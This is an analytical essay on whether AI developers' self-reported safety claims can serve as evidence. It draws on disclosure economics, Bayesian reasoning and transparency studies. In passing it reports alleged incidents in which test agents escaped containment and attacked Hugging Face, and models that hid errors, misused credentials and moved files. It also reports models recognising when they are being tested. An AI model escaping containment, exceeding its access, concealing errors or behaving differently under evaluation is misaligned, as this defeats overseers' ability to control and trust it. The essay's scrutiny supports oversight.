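# How far can AI developers' own statements about their systems be trusted as safety evidence?

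## What do AI developers say about the safety of their systems, and to whom?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France make competing models. Each company trains its models, tests them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, adds safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and then releases them. Outsiders can use the released models, but they cannot watch the training, see little of the testing, and have no access to experimental versions kept inside the company. Most of what they know about the training, testing and unreleased versions therefore comes from the developer.

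A *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a system lacks a danger, that a safeguard works, or that its staff followed a procedure. A *self-report* is a developer's own account of its system, tests or incidents, whether published or given to an authority. The people who make these statements know the system better than anyone else, but they work for companies that could lose sales or draw a regulator's attention if the news is bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public documents seldom include the exact conditions of a test, reasons to think its result applies to other situations, or any sign of whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

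### The channels, from interviews to testimony

Developers talk about safety in at least six settings. These vary widely in formality, but none requires an outsider to confirm a claim before it appears.

Developers' least formal safety statements are interviews, given by executives, and blog posts, written by company staff. Both reach customers, reporters, investors, politicians and the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of developers by an outside panel, describes an interview in which journalists pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, yet maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human kept the final decision. Blog posts allow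 more care than interviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, explains how the company contains experimental models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), blocks harmful actions and monitors what its models do. OpenAI published it two days after the State of California sued the company over alleged failures in containment and monitoring.

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Company researchers write it, and sometimes it includes passages on tests by outside groups. A recent example is the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its sections on biological threats, hacking, safeguards and attacks that plant hidden instructions in material the model reads, along with a report on the model's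 capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Customers, researchers and regulators can all read system cards, though few will read one in full. The card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, ran to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of it, says the reviewer skipped parts.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks name a level of ability that would be dangerous and list the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would keep to such policies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, observes that the companies both write these rules and judge whether they have met them. Anthropic has a detailed, voluntary Responsible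 Scaling Policy and a less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy California's frontier AI law just before the law took effect. A claim that Anthropic "follows its framework" therefore means little unless one knows which framework the speaker means. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges.

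Statements to regulators have fewer readers, sometimes only the agency's own staff. Company lawyers and safety teams prepare them, and the agency sees the finished text. The clearest recent example comes from a lawsuit. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which pleads its facts "on information and belief", alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it has improved safety since the summer, as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading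 and Endangering the Public*.

The public had heard a much smaller number. In September, the company published six new cases and began rolling out a process for staff to report such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. The six and the eighty may not be the same kind of incident, since a model can hide an error without escaping anyone's control. Any bare count has this weakness, because the developer decides what qualifies as an incident.

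In late September, the California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A company's lawyers choose the documents that answer a subpoena, and nobody outside the company knows what is missing when investigators read them. The office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's answers so far amount to public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that is right, the legal order has mostly produced informal public statements such as blog posts.

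Statements under oath are the most formal. A witness testifies before a court or legislature, or signs a declaration, a written statement made under penalty of perjury. Lawyers usually help prepare the statement. Judges, opposing lawyers or legislators hear or read it and can then question the witness. In a well-known early example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the company had spent more than six months on evaluations, attacks by outside testers and tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model GPT-4. The senators had no way to inspect that work themselves, but the oath put Altman at legal risk for a knowing falsehood in a way that a blog post would not have.

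### What a claim is about, and who can test it

Whether outsiders can test a developer's claim depends more on its content than on the channel used to make it. People with *ordinary access*, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers as a paying customer does, may be able to test a claim about the released model, but they cannot test a claim about what happened inside the company.

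| Kind of claim | Invented example | What a customer can test | What takes the developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "The model failed this test in 3% of runs" | Rerun the test on the released model, if the developer published it in enough detail | Which version ran, with what settings, and which results staff left out |
| Training | "We did not train on users' conversations" | Very little | Data inventories, training logs, code |
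| Safeguard | "The model will not help with nerve agents" | Try to get past a refusal | Monitoring, isolation during tests, and any safeguard the user cannot see |
| Procedure | "We finished our safety review before release" | Compare dates and published documents | Minutes, sign-offs, dated test results |
| Forecast | "Serious harm from this model is very unlikely" | Examine the reasoning, and wait | The evidence behind the estimate |
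| Promise | "We will let outside researchers in" | See whether it happens, if the act is a public one | Whether the company kept a promise about its internal conduct |

Measured results look like the most solid row, and some of them are solid. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a standard test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Nobody disputed the figure. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the argument was about the scope of xAI's own rule rather than the score, which others could check.

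Customers who see only a model's answers cannot repeat some other measurements at all. One example is Anthropic's measurement of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator reads each test transcript with tools that expose the model's internal states, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness connects to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models.

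Claims about safeguards divide in the same way. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because the model has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone with an account can attack those protections and publish what gets through. In June, Anthropic had described a different kind of safeguard for Fable 5. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the passage, which said the company would limit the model's usefulness for building rival AI systems and that this measure would "not be visible to the user". A customer who received a poor answer could not have told whether the safeguard or an ordinary failure of the model had caused it.

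Safeguards inside the company are even harder to assess, partly because a word like "monitoring" can cover very different arrangements. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, whereas "monitoring" may suggest a person at a screen. A developer's records can also fail to alert it to an incident. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it.

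Forecasts usually rest on claims of the other kinds. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously harmful tendencies that run through all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has found. The company bases this on experience with its earlier models, experiments in which staff designed the training to go wrong, a judgment about the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. An outsider can assess the reasoning and try some of the tests, but the argument about training depends on Anthropic's records. The company lists ways it might be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can't replace an outside reader's.

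Specific promises become easier to test when they fall due. Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four groups for a pilot (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and set out protocols on scope, secure premises, disputes and publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had described. Anyone can compare the promise with the programme because both are public. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken its word on a pause in AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals define neither what would trigger a pause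 nor who would decide.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

A safety claim can mislead because the speaker is lying, because the speaker is wrong, or because the claim is true but leaves out what matters. It is hard for outsiders to tell which. For example, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its experimental testing, and that in the weeks before the July attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Whoever gave the assurance may have known it was false if staff ignored the signs, but may have been sincere if staff missed them. Only internal messages and testimony could show which happened.

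Plain mistakes are common enough that Anthropic publishes lists of corrections. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to that model, which had come from an older one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it fixed a description of results and several mislabelled charts. These errors are small, and correcting them publicly counts in the company's favour. But readers can notice errors in published text, while far fewer people can catch errors in an unpublished training log. Evaluation awareness could produce a larger kind of honest mistake, in which a developer accurately reports that a model behaved well in tests, but the model did so because it recognised them as tests.

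Omission is the hardest of the three to catch by checking statements one at a time, because each one can be accurate on its own. Gallagher describes a case from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards in question applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

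That same month Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material gain in performance. When Gallagher's group asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the timing suggested to Gallagher that the upgraded mode had been running on a new model all along. If that inference is correct, the spokesperson's statement that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro was false.

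The 43% evaluation-awareness figure for Mythos 5.2 is a milder case. cheema credits Anthropic for measuring evaluation awareness at all, but objects that the company says almost nothing about in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Readers therefore have reason to trust the other test results less, but can't tell how much less.

### Why it matters now

Governments have built their rules on these documents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models puts similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Gallagher reads all of them as leaving verification to the developers. At the federal level, Duball reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*,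 that companies were starting to adopt President Trump's safety framework, which is also self-regulatory. Outside audits could change this, but Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. California says that even the figure of 80 lost-control incidents it now uses against OpenAI in court came from OpenAI.

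## When does a statement by an interested party carry information?

A statement is evidence for what it asserts only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this: it is the probability that the speaker makes the statement if it is true, divided by the probability that they make it if it is false. Some developers would announce that a safeguard works whether or not it did. The likelihood ratio of such an announcement is 1, so it gives listeners no reason to change their minds, even when it is true.

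In an illustrative example, a regulator initially thinks a developer's safeguard against cyberattacks is equally likely to work or fail. Of the developers whose safeguard works, 98% say so, while the other 2% report a failure out of error or excess caution. Of the developers whose safeguard fails, 80% also say it works, some because they are lying and others because they have not checked carefully. The ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.80, or 1.225. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.225 to 1, which is a probability of 55%. Equivalently, among 1,000 such developers, 490 with working safeguards and 400 with failing ones say their safeguard works, so 490 of the 890 assurances, or 55%, are true.

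The assurance has changed the regulator's estimate by five percentage points. Repeating it in an interview and a system card should change the estimate very little further, because a developer willing to mislead in one place would probably mislead in the others.

Now suppose that penalties for false assurances cut the chance that a developer with failing safeguards gives one from 80% to 30%. The ratio rises to 3.27 and belief to 77%, although the developer's words are the same. Anyone judging an assurance therefore needs to know what a developer with failing safeguards would gain and risk by giving it.

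Without the penalties, a developer's admission that its safeguards fail is much stronger evidence than its assurance that they work, which is almost no evidence at all. In this case, 20% of developers with failing safeguards admit the failure, while 2% of developers with working safeguards report one anyway. An admission is therefore 10 times as likely when the safeguards are failing, and it raises the probability of failure from 50% to 91%.

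How confident a listener ends up also depends on their starting belief. After the first assurance, a regulator who began 90% confident in the safeguard ends at 92%, and one who began at 10% ends at 12%. The two can still agree on which reports are better news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that one report is more favourable than another to every listener who is not already certain if and only if its likelihood ratios favour higher quality more strongly. People who distrust a company and people who admire it can therefore debate the likelihood ratio without first agreeing about the company in general.

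### What talk can convey when lying costs nothing

Economists call talk "cheap" when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stayed the same, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

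Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger, the developer wants them 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the level it wants. The regulator can't trust exact reports, because if it believed them, a developer facing a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5. But it can trust two vaguer messages, "low" for anything under 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, so "low" brings 0.35 and "high" brings 0.85. A developer facing a danger of 0.8 wants precautions of 0.7, so it admits that the danger is high, because 0.85 is slightly more than it wants and 0.35 is far too little.

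If the developer wants precautions only 0.05 lower than the regulator does, it can credibly send three distinct messages, but if the gap is 0.25 or more, its messages convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when the parties want the same thing, but when their interests are exactly opposed, neither gains more from talk than from uninformative messages.

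The ratio in the safeguard example would be 1 if false statements carried no penalty and the developer cared only about being believed. Every developer, including those with failing safeguards, would then give any assurance that raised the regulator's confidence. In the example, a fifth of developers with failing safeguards admit the failure, so something must deter them from lying, such as conscience or the fear that an employee will talk. Shared interest could also contribute, because a developer would suffer too if its model caused a catastrophe. This gives it some reason to be frank about dangers of that size, but less reason to be frank about harms that fall mostly on other people.

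*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum. At the other end are games in which the speaker may withhold information but cannot lie about it. Penalties for lying, such as prosecution for perjury, move a developer toward that second end, as does a good chance that someone will check the claim.

### When silence is bad news

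At the other extreme, where sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, theory predicts full disclosure. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100, and they know that the seller has counted. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least three apples", but may not write anything false. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sellers with the best goods disclose first, which makes silence look worse for everyone else, until only those with the worst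 goods have no reason to disclose.

Milgrom reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party such as a regulated firm supplies data to a decision-maker such as a regulator. A seller hides data only when the buyer's opinion without it is at least as good as it would be with it, so the buyer never undervalues the product. But a buyer with accurate expectations is right on average, so a buyer who never undervalues the product never overvalues it either. Hiding data therefore gains the seller nothing. In this equilibrium, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the seller withholds is as bad as it could be.

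The same reasoning applies to vague statements as to complete silence. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A seller who will not stand behind a claim has in effect said nothing. "Our strongest protections yet" is similarly vague, and a reader may fairly wonder why the developer did not give the share of attacks that the protections stopped. Milgrom similarly argues that a buyer who is told a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. Likewise, if a developer reports only that its model fell below a danger threshold, readers may suspect that the model came close.

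Grossman considers warranties for qualities that are too hard to describe or verify. A car buyer can't easily check how well the maker built the car but can see whether it breaks down, so a guarantee against breakdown can replace a statement about construction. If the seller offers less than a full guarantee, the buyer has reason to be suspicious. A developer could similarly promise compensation if its safeguard failed in a defined way, and refusing to do so would be informative if the promise were otherwise practical.

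Readers also have limited time, and the system card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data. In one equilibrium, the seller presents the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every other item is no better than the weakest one presented. Buyers who forget to assume this can be badly misled even if everything the seller says is true. Suppose that a failing safeguard has a 40% chance of passing any one test by luck, and that a developer runs three independent tests and publishes a pass if it gets one. The developer will then truthfully report a pass for about 78% of failing safeguards. That is almost the 80% rate of false assurance in the original example, and the report raises the regulator's belief that the safeguard works only to 56%. If the regulator knew that the developer had run exactly three tests and that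 the safeguard had passed them all, that belief would reach 94%.

So how informative a statement is depends heavily on whether the audience knows what information the speaker has. Milgrom's main result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He recognised that this assumption was extreme and suggested that others study cases where the buyer doesn't know how much data the seller has.

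Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes one of Dye's scenarios, in which the manager may have no evidence, and a manager who has some can pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because the audience can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

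The safeguard example can show how quickly this weakens the inference. Suppose a completely reliable test exists. Developers that pass publish proof, those that fail stay silent, and those that never ran the test have nothing to publish. Suppose also that a developer is equally likely to have never run the test whether or not its safeguard works.

| Developers that never ran the test | Silent developers with working safeguards (of 500) | Silent developers with failing safeguards (of 500) | Belief in failure after silence |
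|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| 10% | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 67% |
| 90% | 450 | 500 | 53% |

A developer's silence about a test result is as damning as the outright admission in the first example if nearly every developer runs the test, but means almost nothing if hardly any do. A rule that made developers run a test and confirm that they had run it would therefore inform the public even if they could keep the result to themselves. Google's two answers about the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 differ in whether they indicate that new tests were run. The first, that existing evaluations applied, left open the possibility that Google had no new results to publish. The second, that further evaluations had confirmed the mode was safe, implied that it did.

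A speaker can also hide the length of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a trader who has had many poor returns and pretends to have a shorter history. This works because the audience does not know how long the trader's incubation period lasted. A developer can shorten its record in the same way whenever it alone decides which of its early trials count as tests.

Another reason developers often give for silence is that publishing details of a safeguard may help attackers or competitors. Such disclosure costs can stop unravelling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that they do so only if they are large enough to offset what the speaker would gain by disclosing. A confidential report to a regulator reveals much less to attackers and competitors than a public one, so the security argument excuses silence towards the public more easily than towards the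 regulator.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies this theory to how old information is. In its model, a speaker has accurately observed something that keeps changing and can pay to certify when the observation was made. Speakers with fresh observations pay, while those with stale ones stay silent, so their audience can't tell them apart. As observations age, the difference in value between an old one and a slightly older one becomes tiny, so any certification cost prevents full disclosure. AI models change from version to version, so there is similar reason to suspect that a test result with no date or version number is old.

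### Are audiences suspicious enough?

In theory, a perfectly rational audience should be extremely sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether real people behave that way. They ran a laboratory game in which a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. They also asked both sides about their beliefs, to see whether senders kept quiet because they expected to benefit from silence, and whether receivers knew what silence meant but failed to act on it.

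Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, in both their beliefs and their actions. The senders' accuracy makes the result more worrying, because they seem to have hidden bad news when they correctly expected to get away with it.

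A made-up example shows how much a trusting audience can overrate developers that withhold their scores. Suppose that a safeguard's score is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that the audience treats a missing score as average, or 3. Developers that score 1 or 2 gain by staying silent. Their average score is 1.5, so the audience's guess is twice the true average. An audience that learned this from feedback would lower its guess to 1.5. Developers that scored 2 would then start to publish, and with further feedback the audience would learn that a missing score means a 1.

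People who judge AI safety claims get little of that feedback. They seldom learn what a developer left out, and when they do, it may be months later and only because of a lawsuit. Regulators have more expertise than the participants in a laboratory game and more reason to be careful, but expertise alone doesn't tell them how often silence has concealed bad news. The experiment suggests that people need to see this happen repeatedly before they act on it.

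### Are statements against interest reliable?

How far to trust a damaging admission depends on how often speakers would make it falsely. People often assume that nobody would. In the worked example, the report of failure had a ratio of 10 because we assumed that only 2% of developers with working safeguards would report a failure. If 10% would, the ratio falls to 2 and belief in failure reaches 67% instead of 91%. If 20% would, the report should not change the regulator's belief.

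A developer might have several reasons to issue a warning that the facts do not support, or to exaggerate one that they do. One reason is advertising. When OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, it acknowledged a danger but also gave security companies a reason to buy the model. Another reason is to influence policy. A company that warns of severe danger may be hoping for rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot, or for public money to study the problem. A warning that serves these motives may still be true and sincere, but the fact that the developer issued it adds less to the other evidence.

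Warnings can also harm a developer by helping its competitors, an effect that outsiders overlook. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is about this effect. A company that announces a model able to find serious software flaws tells its rivals that such a model can be built, which may be worth a lot to them. The same announcement could also attract customers, so one would need to know which effect the company expected to be larger before saying whether the statement was self-serving or against its interests.

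A single warning can contain claims that deserve different levels of trust. "Our model can break into networks" describes an ability, and some buyers will pay for it. "Our monitoring did not notice when it did" describes a failure of control, which is hard to turn into a selling point, so it deserves more of the trust that people give to admissions. The audience also matters, since an ability that impresses investors may alarm a regulator. The developer's record matters too, because one that has issued many warnings that came to nothing has shown that its own rate of false warnings is well above 2%.

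OpenAI's alleged admission to California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times is a fairly strong example of a statement that carries information. It has no obvious advertising value, and the state is now using it in court. But the attorney general has the power to demand OpenAI's records, and a company in that position can benefit from offering a figure before investigators reach their own. If a company wants the count to be low and still reports 80, there is good reason to believe that at least 80 incidents occurred, but much less reason to believe that there were no more.

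Small admissions need separate treatment because they can make a developer look candid at little risk. A developer loses almost nothing by correcting a mislabelled chart. The correction is good evidence about the chart, but it is little evidence of whether the developer would admit that a major safeguard had failed.

### The limit set by honest error

The speakers considered so far know the truth and may prefer not to tell it. Another developer might report every result exactly as it finds it but use tests that miss 40% of failures. It would say "it works" in 98% of the cases where the safeguard works and in 40% of the cases where it does not. That ratio of 2.45 raises belief that the safeguard works to only 71%. Heavier penalties for lying cannot raise it further, because the developer is not lying. Penalties could bring belief to 77% in the earlier case only because those developers were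 able to detect at least 70% of failures. The honest developer's reports of failure are much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 30 and a resulting belief in failure of 97%.

Honest error and concealment can also combine. If tests miss 40% of failures and the developer conceals two-thirds of those it finds, the rate of false assurance is 80%, as in the original example. An outsider who sees only the 80% can't tell how much of it comes from the tests. The two problems need different remedies, which work much better together than alone. Improving the tests until they miss only 10% of failures, while the developer still conceals two-thirds of those it finds, raises belief from 55% to 58%. Ending the concealment without improving the tests raises it to 71%. Doing both raises it to 91%.

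Penalising developers only for statements they know to be false may make their testing worse, because a developer that never looks for a failure can wrongly deny it without being penalised. Penalising every false assurance, including honest mistakes, would give developers a reason to test more carefully, but also a reason to say less.

Nobody knows the true miss rate for most tests of AI systems, and evaluation awareness is one reason to think it could be high. Outside testers have less motive to conceal failures, but they won't necessarily miss fewer of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, reports an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricted access makes outside evaluators more likely to overlook problems. They define access by what the evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they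 have. In the example, a favorable report from an independent tester who misses 20% of failures can raise belief in a safeguard to 83%. If a short deadline and limited access double the misses, the same report raises it only to 71%, as would a report from an honest developer with poor tests.

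## How often do safety claims hold up when outsiders check them?

No study has established what share of developers' safety claims are true. Researchers have instead measured whether claims come with evidence, whether reports include the details a reader needs, and whether an outsider could repeat the tests. Safety claims do badly on these measures, usually worse than claims about what models can do. There is less evidence on whether outsiders get the same scores that developers publish, and the results are mixed.

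### How much evidence comes with a claim?

Mahule (2026), in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Mahule used a three-point scale that followed the policy of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

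An unsubstantiated claim can still be true. Suppose a developer writes that it tested a model for help with chemical weapons and found nothing of concern, but names no test and gives no result. The claim is unsubstantiated even if the developer tested thoroughly and the model is harmless, because a reader cannot tell that developer from one that barely tested the model.

The sample also limits how far the figures apply to the largest companies. Mahule took the claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many developers' models through common tests. Model cards are usually much shorter than system cards, and anyone who posts a model on Hugging Face can write one. The site mostly hosts models that people can download, so its cards are a poor guide to the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish with their most capable models.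 The HELM reports, about a quarter of the documents, are not developers' self-reports.

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly what one would get by treating all 412 claims as independent. But more than four claims came from each document on average, and a careless author probably wrote several weak claims in the same card, so the range should probably be wider. It also doesn't account for the chance that another reader would have graded the claims differently.

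*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) looked at frontier developers more directly, though with a much smaller sample of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It used a six-part rubric to test whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) passed. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 13% to 33%.

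The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and outsiders' lack of access to what they would need to repeat the test. Developers could easily fix the wording and could describe most procedures in a few more pages. Providing access is harder because it may mean sharing a private test or letting outsiders use an unreleased model.

### What do the reports leave out?

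A report can describe a test in detail but omit who ran it and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025. They used nine criteria, each scored from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. The reports scored highest on the evaluation's limitations (1.30) and what it covered (1.25). They scored much lower on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on "integrity" (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and their conflicts of interest.

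Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access to the model, computing resources or time. Readers of the other 13 can't judge whether the evaluators missed failures because they had too little time or access. No report listed changes that would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American governments' AI institutes. They averaged slightly under 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the 13 developer reports, but all seven scored zero on integrity. The only three reports that scored above zero on integrity came from developers, two from Google and one from Cohere, and the details they gave were mostly about people hired to take the same tests for comparison. The outside evaluators' reports therefore did not give readers enough information to judge the evaluators'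 independence.

Staufer and colleagues marked how thoroughly the reports described the evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. A developer could get full marks for review by admitting that it had no outside review and justifying the decision. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, so the marks are weak evidence about the much longer system cards of 2026.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of the index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, including whether an outsider could repeat a company's tests. They counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had published the code and prompts.

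| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, of 13 | Companies whose evaluation outsiders could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of its abilities | 12 | 2 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests at release, and only IBM's were reproducible. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish ability tests because good scores attract customers, but that disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests. An outsider could therefore reproduce a high score and still not know whether the model had solved the problems or seen the answers.

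Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the team had made several others stricter. Participation shows companies' reluctance more clearly. Only 30% of those approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to the project's summary page.

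Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, which is good for judgments of this kind. But the companies then saw their initial scores and could reply, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. The Index therefore partly rewards the effort companies put into answering. It also gives points for disclosing information without establishing that the information is accurate. It covers models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced them.

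*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers concluded that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Publishing code and prompts would not have been enough, because some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems or proprietary methods, some on very large amounts of computing power, and some on settings that the public version of the model does not offer. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with others and about test material that had leaked into training data.

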